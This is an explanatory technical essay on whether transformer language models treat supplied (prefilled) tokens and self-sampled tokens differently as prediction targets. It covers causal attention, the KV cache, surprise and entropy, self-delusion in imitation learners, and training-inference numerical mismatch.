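# Prefilled text versus self-generated tokens as prediction targets in transformers

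## How supplied and sampled tokens enter a transformer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write by picking one token using these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. The model's input therefore includes both supplied tokens, which come from outside sources such as a user's question, a document or a web search result, and self-generated tokens, which come from the model's own output.

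The network predicts the next token at every position, whether the text is supplied or self-generated. A supplied token may have had almost no probability under the network's prediction, while a self-generated token is sampled from that prediction. It is an open question whether this difference determines if the network internally compares its prediction with the actual token, or whether it never makes such a comparison.

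Much of the interest in this question comes from theories that tie valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of an emotion, to prediction error. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, defined valence as the negative rate of change of free energy, a quantity that sets an upper bound on how improbable an agent's sensations are under its own model of the world. On their definition, a state is bad while the world increasingly violates the agent's expectations, good while it increasingly meets them, and neutral while free energy is steady, even if it is high. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, similarly equate felt valence with the *expected* rate at which prediction error will fall. If such a theory applied to language models, it would matter a good deal whether they contain prediction errors, and over which tokens, but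 it is far from clear that one does. Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, reserves valence for systems that maintain themselves, and denies it to language models because they neither avoid nor repair damage to their weights. Even in people, prediction error seems to explain only part of valence. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, asked participants to rate their feelings during a gambling task, and found that the reward itself and its comparison with what another choice would have paid also contributed.

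### From question to reply

Bari, Hegde and de Veciana (2025), in *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference*, use a convenient example: the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and the reply "It is Paris." Suppose that the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the question into seven, six words and a question mark. The network turns each token into a vector, its embedding. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that every position has for itself. Each layer of the network computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. After layer $\ell$ it is simply the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far:

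$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \Delta h^{(k)}$$

A layer has two parts. Its feed-forward part works on each position separately. Its attention part moves information between positions. From the residual stream at position $i$ the network computes a query $q_i$, and from the stream at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The match between query and keys settles how much of each value position $i$ takes in:

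$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_j \cdot q_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(k_m \cdot q_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of these vectors. The sums stop at $i$, and that is all that "causal attention" means: "France" can draw on "capital", and "capital" can never draw on "France". Only the question mark, in seventh place, has access to the whole question. The next-token prediction comes from this last position, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) therefore treats as the natural place to look for any computation that needs the full input. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) draws a further consequence from the same design. Because every component reads from the residual stream and writes to it, the stream is the only channel between layers and between positions. Any comparison of a prediction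 with its outcome would have to run through it.

After the last layer, a matrix (the unembedding) converts the stream into one score $z_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A piece of ordinary code outside the network then draws a token at random. It has one main setting, the temperature $T$, which divides the scores before the softmax:

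$$p_T(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w/T)}{\sum_v \exp(z_v/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ the code samples from the model's distribution unchanged. Suppose it has already drawn "It" and "is", and the network now gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "located" 0.06, "the" 0.03 and "Lyon" 0.01 (invented figures, with the rest of the vocabulary at zero). At temperature 1 the code picks "Lyon" about once in a hundred draws, at 0.5 about once in 8,000, and at 2 about seven times in a hundred. At temperature zero, by convention, it always takes the most likely token. The network receives only the result of the draw. If the code draws "Paris", the embedding of "Paris" enters at the tenth position, and the layers run again to produce a distribution for the eleventh. The loop ends when the code draws a special stop token.

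### One pass for the prompt, one pass per sampled token

The seven tokens of the question do not need seven runs. The software has them all from the start, so it computes them side by side, in what engineers call the prefill phase. The reply has to go one token at a time, in the decode phase, because the input to each step is the result of the last draw. *PrefillShare* (2026) writes both phases with a single function, $\mathcal{F}_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights:

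$$(y_1, \mathcal{C}_n) = \mathcal{F}_\theta(X, \emptyset), \qquad (y_t, \Delta\mathcal{C}_t) = \mathcal{F}_\theta(y_{t-1}, \mathcal{C}_{\text{past}})$$

$X$ is the whole prompt of $n$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token sampled at step $t$, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the KV cache. The cache holds the keys and values computed at every layer for every earlier position, so the network doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. By the formula in *Stream2LLM* (2026), a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide stores 262,144 numbers per token, or about half a megabyte at two bytes each, if every attention head keeps its own keys and values. Many models share them among heads to save memory. The cache doesn't store the output distribution from which a token was sampled, or a label marking the token as sampled or supplied.

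A transformer also predicts the token that follows each supplied token. Its final state at "the", the third token, encodes a prediction of the fourth, but the fourth token is "capital" regardless of that prediction. Serving software seldom converts these predictions into probabilities because it needs only the one at the end of the prompt. The network processes the third and fourth positions at the same time, and only causal attention prevents the third from using information from the fourth.

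### Prompts, prefilled responses and text read again

Chat software labels the speakers with marker tokens, which are also supplied. It wraps the user's question in markers, adds another to open the assistant's turn, and often puts the operator's instructions, called the system prompt, before everything else. The user's turn usually holds supplied text and the assistant's turn usually holds sampled text, but the markers don't guarantee this.

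An ordinary prompt is supplied text outside the assistant's turn. Documents and tool results usually count as part of the prompt. A prefilled response is supplied text inside the assistant's turn, treated as if the model had written it. For example, a developer can place "It is Lyon" directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn and let the model continue. A prefilled response is easily confused with the prefill phase, which every prompt goes through whether or not the response is prefilled.

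Text that the model sampled in one run becomes supplied text when it is submitted again in a later run. Suppose the user follows up with "And of Italy?" The network itself retains nothing between requests, so the software resubmits the whole conversation, including the model's earlier answer, "It is Paris." The serving system may still have the keys and values for those words and load them from memory, a technique that *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) calls prefix caching. If it has discarded them, it computes them again from the words, in parallel with the rest of the prompt.

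A second pair of terms is useful for this last case. On-policy text is text that the model itself generated in the current context, and off-policy text is text from any other source. "It is Paris." is still on-policy when the software sends it back, although it is no longer sampled. Experiments often rely on supplying on-policy text in this way. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) collected replies to the same twenty prompts from five chat models and ran all of them through one of the five, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every token in that test was supplied, including those in Llama's own replies, so a test of this design can show how familiar text affects a model but not whether live sampling adds anything.

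### Surprise, entropy and excess surprise

The surprise of a token $w$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Entropy is the average surprise to expect if the next token comes from the model's own distribution. Excess surprise is the difference between them:

$$S(w) = -\ln p(w), \qquad H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v), \qquad S(w) - H$$

Natural logarithms give surprise and entropy in nats. In the example, the entropy after "It is" is 0.41 nats. "Paris" has a surprise of 0.11 and an excess of −0.31, which is negative because the most likely token is always less surprising than the average. "Lyon" has a surprise of 4.61 and an excess of 4.19.

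At temperature 1, the small negative values and the rare large positive ones average to zero over many draws. This follows from the definition of entropy, and Asvin G. and Lindsey rely on it when they note that the expected surprise of a model's own token equals the entropy of the distribution before it. It doesn't hold at other temperatures. If the code samples at temperature 0.5 but scores the tokens against the original probabilities, the average surprise drops to 0.12 nats and the average excess to −0.29; at temperature 2 the average excess is +0.85. The sampling temperature, which is set outside the network, can therefore keep the average surprise of self-generated text below or above the entropy of the model's predictions.

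The excess often averages out to near zero for supplied text, although nothing forces it to. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) measured the same difference on text written by people and found that the values clustered around zero. An average near zero therefore does not show that the model wrote the text. However, a developer supplying text can put "Lyon" after "It is" every time, whereas sampling at temperature 1 puts it there once in a hundred times.

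*Advancing Decoding Strategies* (2025) uses the absolute value of this measure, so a token can be untypical because it is either too predictable or too surprising. Asvin G. and Lindsey instead divide the measure by the entropy, giving $(S-H)/H$. This makes contexts with very different uncertainty comparable, but the ratio becomes very sensitive to entropy when the model is nearly certain. For example, a token with a probability of one in a thousand has a relative excess of about 2.5 when the entropy is 2 nats, and more than 300 when it is 0.02 nats.

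### What training compares, and what happens in use

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program outside the network holds the complete text and therefore always has the real next token to hand. It runs the network over the text, looks up the probability that the network gave to each token that in fact came next, and averages the surprise:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \ln P_\theta(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \ldots, t_i)$$

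This is the training loss. Minimising it maximises the likelihood of the training corpus, which is how *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the goal. The program then works out how each weight contributed to the loss and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The loss itself is never an input to the network. Asvin G. and Lindsey stress that the model's outputs never become its inputs during this stage. A freshly pretrained network has therefore processed only supplied text.

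Post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, usually trains the model only on the tokens in the assistant's turns. It may also reward those tokens for something other than likelihood, such as task success or human raters' approval.

In ordinary use, no program computes a loss and no weights change. Only the text and the cache grow from one token to the next. Any comparison between a prediction and its outcome would have to happen within the network's forward computation, across its layers and positions.

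An outside observer can still calculate surprise for a model in use, but must choose a target to measure it against. Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, gave GPT-2 XL, an early model, English idioms without their last word and calculated $-\ln q(x^*)$ for both the real last word and the model's own top choice. They preferred the second target for live use because the real word may not be available then. Surprise measured against the model's own choice uses no outside information, so it measures only the model's confidence. It still separated right from wrong completions of the idioms well (0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), because the model was mostly right when it was confident. They acknowledge that this measure would miss a confident mistake.

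### Four conditions for an error comparison

An error comparison inside the network requires four things.

1. An available prediction: some trace of what the network expected is present at the place where the comparison would happen.
2. An available target: the token, or other outcome, against which to check the prediction is present there too.
3. A represented mismatch: the network's internal state carries the difference between the two, as something distinct from either.
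4. A use: later processing depends on that difference.

Predictive-processing theories of the brain include all four. In Fernández Velasco and Loev's scheme, prediction units send expectations down a hierarchy, and separate error units send the discrepancies back up to revise the next predictions. *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) gives the standard formula for the error as $\varepsilon = o - g(\mu)$, the observation minus the value predicted from current beliefs. Pretraining also has all four, with the loss as the mismatch and the weight update as its use, but the training program makes the comparison. In the idiom experiment, the experimenters calculated a mismatch, but the network did not use it.

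The third and fourth conditions need separate evidence. A simple statistical probe may be able to decode surprise from the residual stream even though no later layer uses it. Conversely, a model will continue differently after "Lyon" than after "Paris", but this difference alone does not show that the network represented "Lyon" as a departure from its prediction, because different inputs can produce different outputs without any comparison to the prediction.

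The origin of a token bears most directly on the second condition. When a developer supplies "Lyon", the network's probabilities play no part in the choice. When the sampling code draws "Lyon", the token and its 4.61 nats of surprise are the same, but the code draws it from the network's own distribution, which gave it a one-in-a-hundred chance. Whether a token chosen this way can serve as a target is disputed.

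## The view that only supplied text gives the model a target

A prediction isn't really tested if the predictor also decides the outcome, which is a reason to say that a sampled "Lyon" is not a target. Imagine a weather forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance. Without checking the weather, she spins a wheel that lands on "rain" seven times in ten and logs the result as the day's weather. Over the years, her log will match her forecasts very well, however badly they predict the actual weather. At temperature 1, the sampling code works like the wheel, and at temperature 0 it works like a forecaster who always logs the weather she thought most likely.

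Supplied text can test a model's predictions against facts that the model had no part in producing. Suppose a user asks the model to guess where she was born, and it gives "Lyon" a probability of 1%. If she then types "Lyon", she adds a fact about her birthplace to the conversation. The sampling code could also draw "Lyon", but this would add no information about her birthplace, because a sampled token depends only on the model's prediction and a random number. At temperature 1, the expected surprise of a sampled token equals the entropy of the prediction, however poor the prediction is, so the average surprise on sampled tokens doesn't reveal poor predictions.

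No author appears to defend exactly this view in print. The closest source is a DeepMind report on why a model that has learned to predict an expert can go wrong when it acts in the expert's place. The report discusses what a model may infer from its own actions, but does not claim that sampled tokens cannot be targets.

### Two boxes, a prize and a frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) begins with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement has probability 1/2. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model then learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. $\Theta$ is the number of the box with the prize, $A$ is the box that the expert or the model opens, and $O$ is its contents, $+1$ for the prize and $-1$ for the frog. The records contain $A$ and $O$ but not $\Theta$.

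The model predicts well as a spectator. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a 1/2 probability of holding the prize. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, because this expert always opens the box with the prize.

Now the model has to choose for itself. It samples from its own prediction, which is 1/2 for each box, and gets box 1. If it conditions on this choice, meaning that it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule just as it did for the expert's choice, it computes

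$$P(\Theta=1 \mid A=1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

and again expects a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain after choosing box 2. In fact the choice was a coin toss, and half the time the box will hold the frog. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion: the model takes its own action as evidence about the world.

Their remedy separates observing a variable from setting it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a farmer's sprinkler. How long it has been running tells an onlooker something about the season, but tells nothing to the person who set it, because the season had no say in the matter. The notation $do(A)$ marks a variable that someone has set. Setting $A$ cuts the link from $\Theta$ to $A$, so the expert's reliability drops out of the calculation:

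$$P(\Theta=1 \mid do(A=1)) = P(\Theta=1) = \tfrac12$$

$$P(O=+1 \mid do(A=1)) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

The model now correctly gives each box a probability of one half, so it can learn from opening one. If box 1 holds the frog, the prize must be in box 2, and the surprise of seeing the frog is 0.69 nats, the same as for either side of a fair coin. The deluded model gave the frog a probability of zero because the records contain no case in which a choice led to a frog. Its surprise is therefore infinite, and Bayes' rule cannot give it updated probabilities. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn only from the effects of its actions, never from the actions themselves. In text generation, sampling a token corresponds to choosing a box, and only text that comes back from outside the model can show that a prediction was wrong.

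The damage builds up over repeated choices. Suppose an expert faces five slot machines, of which the best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best machine six times in ten and each of the others one time in ten. A model imitating this expert starts by giving each machine a 1/5 probability of being the best. Suppose it picks machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its pick as evidence, the pick multiplies the odds of machine 3 against any rival by six, and the loss only divides them by three. The probability for machine 3 therefore rises to 1/3 despite the loss. If the model treats the pick as its own action and updates only on the loss, the probability falls to 1/13. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs where it counted its picks as evidence,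 but ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs where it did not.

### The model's own words as evidence

In language, the hidden variable is the information that the writers of the training text had and the model lacks. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the name of a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". At the next step, its input includes the claim that Maxwell is the author. People who wrote such claims in the training text had usually seen the paper, so the model may build on its guess as if it came from someone who had seen the paper.

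Ortega and colleagues work through a case with four words. A person supplies $x_1$ and $x_3$, the model generates $x_2$, and the question is what should come fourth. Let $\theta$ stand for what the person knows or intends. Because the model set $x_2$ itself, the correct probability of each possible $\theta$ is proportional to

$$P(\theta)\; P(x_1 \mid \theta)\; P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2)$$

Ordinary prediction would include one more factor, $P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)$, which is the evidence $x_2$ would have provided if the person had written it. A transformer receives the same token whether the person or the model wrote it, so it could distinguish the two cases only if training had taught it to treat "Maxwell" and "Maxwell, which I wrote myself" as separate symbols.

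Ortega and colleagues come closest to saying that targets must come from outside the model when they describe their proposed training scheme. At each action step, the model predicts what the expert would do, then samples its own action, which goes into its memory. The expert then supplies the correct action, and the loss is the surprisal of that action under the model's prediction. After each observation, the loss is the surprisal of what the environment returned. The model's own action affects what happens next but is never a target.

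They also compare their rule with the way the brain handles its own movements. When the motor system sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called the efference copy, to the sensory system so that the sensory system doesn't mistake the body's own actions for outside events. This may be why people cannot tickle themselves. The comparison only partly supports the view. The brain checks the touch on the skin rather than the command, just as the model should learn from the contents of the box rather than from its choice. But the person causes that touch, and on the usual account the brain uses the copy to predict it and responds to whatever the prediction missed. The brain therefore compares self-caused events with predictions too. A transformer also has no built-in counterpart to the efference copy, since nothing in its input or cache marks a token as its own.

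### Evidence and mismatch

The forecaster's log is useless for checking her skill, but if she forecasts rain and the wheel lands on "sun", she can still see that the two differ. Similarly, the sampled "Lyon" provides no new information about France, but it was sampled even though the network gave it a probability of 0.01. The prize-or-frog result does not rule out that a network could represent and use the difference between its prediction and the token, even when the token carries no evidence about the world.

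The difference could even be useful. If a model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and its reply now reads "It is Lyon", there is good reason for the model to correct it. A token treated as an intervention still matters for later predictions. In the calculation for the boxes, $A$ no longer counts as evidence about where the prize is, but the prediction of what is inside the opened box still depends on which box the model opened.

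Even as a claim about evidence, the view holds only under certain conditions. Ortega and colleagues point out that the result depends on what causes what. If choosing a box determined where the prize went, the model would be right to infer the prize's location from its own choice. Fiction often works this way, because when a model writes that the heroine's name is Clara, that becomes her name. The delusion also disappears when the context already contains everything the expert knew, because the choice then adds no information. This is nearly true of a question about the capital of France, but not of one about a stranger's birthplace.

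The delusion itself is the strongest evidence against the view. The deluded model went from 1/2 to certainty because of a choice it had made at random, which could not happen if sampled tokens had no effect on later predictions. The rule that a model should not learn from its own actions describes how a model ought to reason, and Ortega and colleagues say that a language model which doesn't separate actions from observations will delude itself. So their argument doesn't support the idea that existing networks treat sampled tokens as anything less than supplied ones. It also doesn't directly support the opposite idea of an internal error comparison, since a changed prediction alone does not show one.

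Douglas and colleagues produced the delusion in a small transformer trained on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed at random. The experts always knew the full combination and got it right first time. The model could only guess the last five switches, but it had never seen a wrong guess, so it predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses too. Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion as the KL divergence (how far apart two probability distributions are) between the model's predictions about whether the lock would open and the truth. They then trained the model further on games it had played itself, with its failures marked as failures. The divergence fell from 1.39 to 0.18, although the model opened the lock only 17 per cent of the time, up from 16. It had learned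 from the effects of its actions, as the theory recommends. However, this was a toy game built to produce the delusion, and the correction required changing the weights, which does not happen in ordinary use.

Something similar may happen in larger systems. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term self-conditioning for cases where a model's earlier outputs mislead it, for example when it overestimates its progress because it trusts what it wrote before. From a manual reading of failed runs, the paper estimates that roughly 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, resemble this pattern. The share is 33 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. The paper acknowledges that judging which steps were correct is subjective, so the figures are better evidence that the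 problem is common than of its exact frequency.

### User replies and tool results

In most real use, supplied and sampled text alternate. A user replies to the model's answer, or a program carries out the model's instruction and adds the result to the context. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work in a computer terminal, where the output of each command becomes part of the input for the next. If the model runs some tests, predicts that they will pass and gets an error message back, that message is the kind of target the view requires. It comes from outside the model, even though the model's own command produced it.

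User replies can serve the same role. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, saying the menu has tacos. Each time the assistant agrees, but when asked again it goes back to cheeseburgers. The corrections are observations, and an assistant that gave them proper weight and discounted its own earlier answers would have settled on tacos after the first correction.

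But text from outside isn't always independent of the model. If an agent writes a file and then prints it, the terminal returns the agent's own words. A user may quote the model's answer back to it. Even when the model didn't write the text, it can partly control how predictable the text is by choosing the command. Shrivastava and colleagues trained agents to predict terminal output as well as to solve tasks. If they gave prediction too much weight, training could collapse into runs whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful. An outside source is therefore only a rough guide to whether a token could have contradicted the model's prediction. A test result can be more independent of the model than a printed file, although the terminal supplies both.

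### How far post-training trains these predictions

A tool result can contradict a model's prediction only if the prediction was reasonably definite. Pretraining teaches the network to predict every kind of text, including dialogues and terminal logs, but post-training mostly leaves user replies and tool results out of the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, makes it a firm rule that the loss should cover only tokens the model produced, because the model has no control over a tool's output. On the view considered here, tool results are good targets for that same reason.

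The tokens that do enter the loss can be supplied or generated by the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the assistant's turns are usually demonstrations by a person or another model, so the targets are still supplied text. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own responses, and the training program makes their tokens more or less likely depending on the reward, rather than treating them as correct answers for the model to predict.

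Leaving tool results out of the training targets can make a model worse at predicting them. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, in which terminal output made up about 45 per cent of the tokens. They trained one version of each model only on the commands and reasoning, as is standard, and another on the output too. On 300 sessions held back from training, the standard version predicted terminal output worse than the original model over most of the sequence, while the other version predicted it better. At the start of training, the weight changes that would improve prediction of the commands and reasoning were much like those that would improve prediction of the output, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). Within 20 of the 781 training steps,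 the similarity had fallen to the level of noise. After that, getting better at writing commands no longer helped the model predict their results.

Reinforcement learning alone doesn't seem to repair this. Shrivastava and colleagues tested their agents on 2,168 terminal sessions recorded from a stronger model. They found that standard reinforcement learning hardly changed how well the agents predicted terminal output, even though the agents solved more tasks. Adding output prediction to the loss lowered Qwen3-14B's average surprise from 0.24 to 0.07 nats on one set of tasks and from 0.39 to 0.31 on another. It also raised the model's success rate on the public benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 5.2 to 10.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found a more mixed benefit on the same benchmark after reinforcement learning. Their smaller model improved from 5.6 to 7.2 per cent on single attempts, while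 their larger one did slightly worse on single attempts but solved more tasks when given sixteen tries at each.

Developers who do train on tool results may not want the largest errors to count most. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) argues that much of what an environment returns is noise, and replaces the usual loss, $-\ln p$, with $1-p$, which weakens the training signal most for surprising tokens. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the gradient on the token's logit has a size of 0.99 under the usual loss and about 0.01 under the replacement. The method also drops tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence, so the model learns mainly from tokens to which it gave a moderate probability.

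The evidence is thinner for user replies. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had 11 post-trained models answer a question and then write the user's next message. At temperature zero, most of them almost never produced a message that responded to the answer. Many repeated the original question or carried on as the assistant. Five of the eight Qwen3.5 models never produced a responsive message on a set of school mathematics problems, but one of those five, with 27 billion parameters, did so 22 per cent of the time at a higher temperature. The test measures what a model writes in the user's place, not how much probability it would give to a real user's reply. Correct answers to mathematics problems also invite few follow-ups. Still, the results suggest that a model's most likely guess at what the user will say next is often poor, even when its answer is right.

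Even when post-training excluded tool results from the loss, a model can assign an error message a far lower probability than the output it predicted. How a network handles such unlikely tokens in the middle of its own work is an open question. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested simple prompts, not long agent sessions, in which the model's text and outside text alternate every few lines.

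## The view that a token's origin makes no difference

A transformer's input does not mark which tokens the model generated, so the network receives the same sequence whether a developer supplied "It is Lyon" or the sampling code drew it. With the same weights, it therefore computes the same activations (the vectors inside its layers). On this view, the network compares its prediction with the token "Lyon" either in both cases or in neither.

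### Same tokens, same activations

The argument goes layer by layer. The first layer works only from the token embeddings and fixed weights, so its output at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position and their order. The second layer works from the first layer's output, and so on to the top. For every layer $\ell$ and position $i$, then,

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell(t_1, \ldots, t_i; \theta)$$

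where $t_1, \ldots, t_i$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The random number that the sampling code used to pick $t_i$ appears nowhere in this formula, and neither does the temperature. Suppose some part of the network measures the mismatch between the prediction at the ninth position and the token at the tenth. That measurement is a function of the same vectors, so it has the same value in both cases.

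Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, state formally that the residual vectors at any one layer determine the output distribution, "independent of how that state was produced". They also ran something close to a direct test, in which six small models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, each generated 30 tokens twice, always choosing the most likely token. In one run, the software kept the KV cache, as in ordinary decoding. In the other, it discarded the cache after each step and reprocessed the whole text, including the model's own earlier tokens, which amounts to treating the model's output as supplied text. All 30 tokens matched in all six models.

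Matching tokens are weaker evidence than matching activations, because small changes in the probabilities often leave the most likely token unchanged. But Qasim and colleagues also recomputed the cached keys and values from the residual stream and got exactly the same numbers in every layer with full attention. In one model, Gemma 3, the keys did not match in the layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. This mismatch came from how the recomputation numbered positions within the window and was unrelated to who wrote the tokens.

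The objection from timing does not show that a sampled token has better access to the network's finished prediction than a prefilled one. In decoding, the network finishes its prediction before the next token arrives, whereas in prefill it processes both positions in parallel. In both cases, each layer reads only its own keys and values from earlier positions, and these are the same whether the network computed them in parallel or beforehand.

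The equivalence requires the same tokens, not just the same text. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that converting sampled tokens to text and tokenising the text again can change the sequence. A model might write "Lyon" as "Ly" and "on" where the tokeniser would use one token. The rest of the context must match too. If "It is Lyon" appears in the user's turn, the activations will differ from those in the assistant's turn because different markers precede the words.

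A network may still react differently to its own writing, as Asvin G. and Lindsey found when they measured how uncertain models were on their own and other models' text. But it can only react to the tokens themselves, so it would react the same way to identical text from another source. This is also why a model can treat its own guess as an expert's, which is called self-delusion.

This is consistent with the argument about the two boxes, because the two views define a target differently. The first requires that a target be able to correct the model about the world, so the token's source matters, and two identical computations can differ in whether they test anything. The second requires only that the target be present in the network alongside the prediction, which makes its source irrelevant. The second definition seems to fit better with theories that tie feeling to processes inside a system,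 because a token's history can't affect those processes unless it leaves some trace in them.

### Rounding errors and altered activations

The formula describes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 16-bit floating-point numbers, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, because the format can't represent 2049, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. Software often adds numbers in a different order when it processes one token at a time than when it processes a whole prompt, so the same tokens can produce slightly different activations.

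This is a practical problem in reinforcement learning, where one program samples a response and another recomputes the probabilities of its tokens for training. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two programs using the same weights. The average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest were close to 1 nat, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one mathematics answer by Qwen3-8B, the sampling program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break, with a probability of 0.56. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that text from the first program is, strictly speaking, off-policy for the second.

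The zero-mismatch study then removed the difference by using a sampling program, VeXact, that shares its model code with the training program and always adds numbers in the same order. The probabilities at sampling and at rereading agreed to the last bit. This is probably the best evidence for the equivalence, because only the arithmetic had changed, and the tokens were still sampled in one case and supplied in the other.

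Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, report a much larger effect. They ran three models with and without a cache in 16-bit arithmetic, and the two runs produced different text in all 31,500 comparisons, even when the code always took the most likely token. Qasim and colleagues, by contrast, found identical outputs, although their runs were shorter (30 tokens against 128). The size of the effect is hard to judge, because the average KL divergence between the two runs is above 10 in one of Chodavarapu and Xu's experiments and about 0.11 in another. More usefully, they found that 32-bit arithmetic eliminated every difference in the chosen tokens, which again points to rounding as the cause.

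A network could in principle use rounding errors as a clue to a token's origin, but the clue would be unreliable. Rounding errors vary with hardware, software and the number of requests a server handles together, so even the same prompt can produce slightly different activations from one run to the next.

The equivalence also fails when someone changes the activations directly. Asvin G. and Lindsey did this both by adding a vector to a model's residual stream as it wrote and by overwriting part of its KV cache. In the cache experiments, they replaced the keys and values of the user's question with those from a different question, while the visible text stayed the same. Resubmitting that text without the replacement would produce the ordinary activations, so the tokens alone don't determine what the network computed the first time. The equivalence fails too when developers update the weights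 after a model has written something and then have the new version read it. But these cases don't separate sampled text from supplied text, because a researcher can just as easily steer a model while it reads a document.

### Surprise in sampled tokens

A model can generate a token to which it assigned a low probability, because code outside the network samples the token. At temperature 1, the network's state when it makes the prediction determines the probability of each token, but not which one the code will pick.

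Suppose the network gives three tokens, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their surprises are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats, and the entropy is 0.80. If the code draws C, the token is 1.50 nats more surprising than expected, exactly as it would be if a user had typed it. What the source changes is how often each token turns up, and so the average:

| Source of the token | A | B | C | Average excess surprise (nats) |
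|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Always taking the top token | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Outside text that favours C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.90 |
| Outside text that strongly favours A | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.31 |
| Outside text without C | 0.645 | 0.355 | 0 | 0 |

Outside text is therefore not always more surprising than the model expects. If $p$ is the model's distribution and $r$ the source's, the average excess is

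$$\mathbb{E}_r[S] - H(p) = \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) + H(r) - H(p)$$

The KL divergence is never negative. The other two terms compare how unpredictable the source is with how unpredictable it would be if it followed the model's probabilities. A legal boilerplate clause or a repetitive log file can be so regular that these terms outweigh the divergence, even though the model's probabilities are wrong. In the last row of the table they cancel it, so an average excess of zero doesn't prove that the model's probabilities are right.

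A finer measure of error does separate that last row from the first. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines the prediction error as a list with one entry per vocabulary token. Each entry is 1 for the token that arrived, or 0 for any other token, minus that token's predicted probability. If A arrives, the error in the example is (0.3, −0.2, −0.1). If C arrives, it is (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9). When the code samples from the predicted distribution, each entry averages to zero. For outside text, the average error is $r - p$, which is zero only if the source has exactly the model's probabilities. For the text without C, it is (−0.055, 0.155, −0.1).

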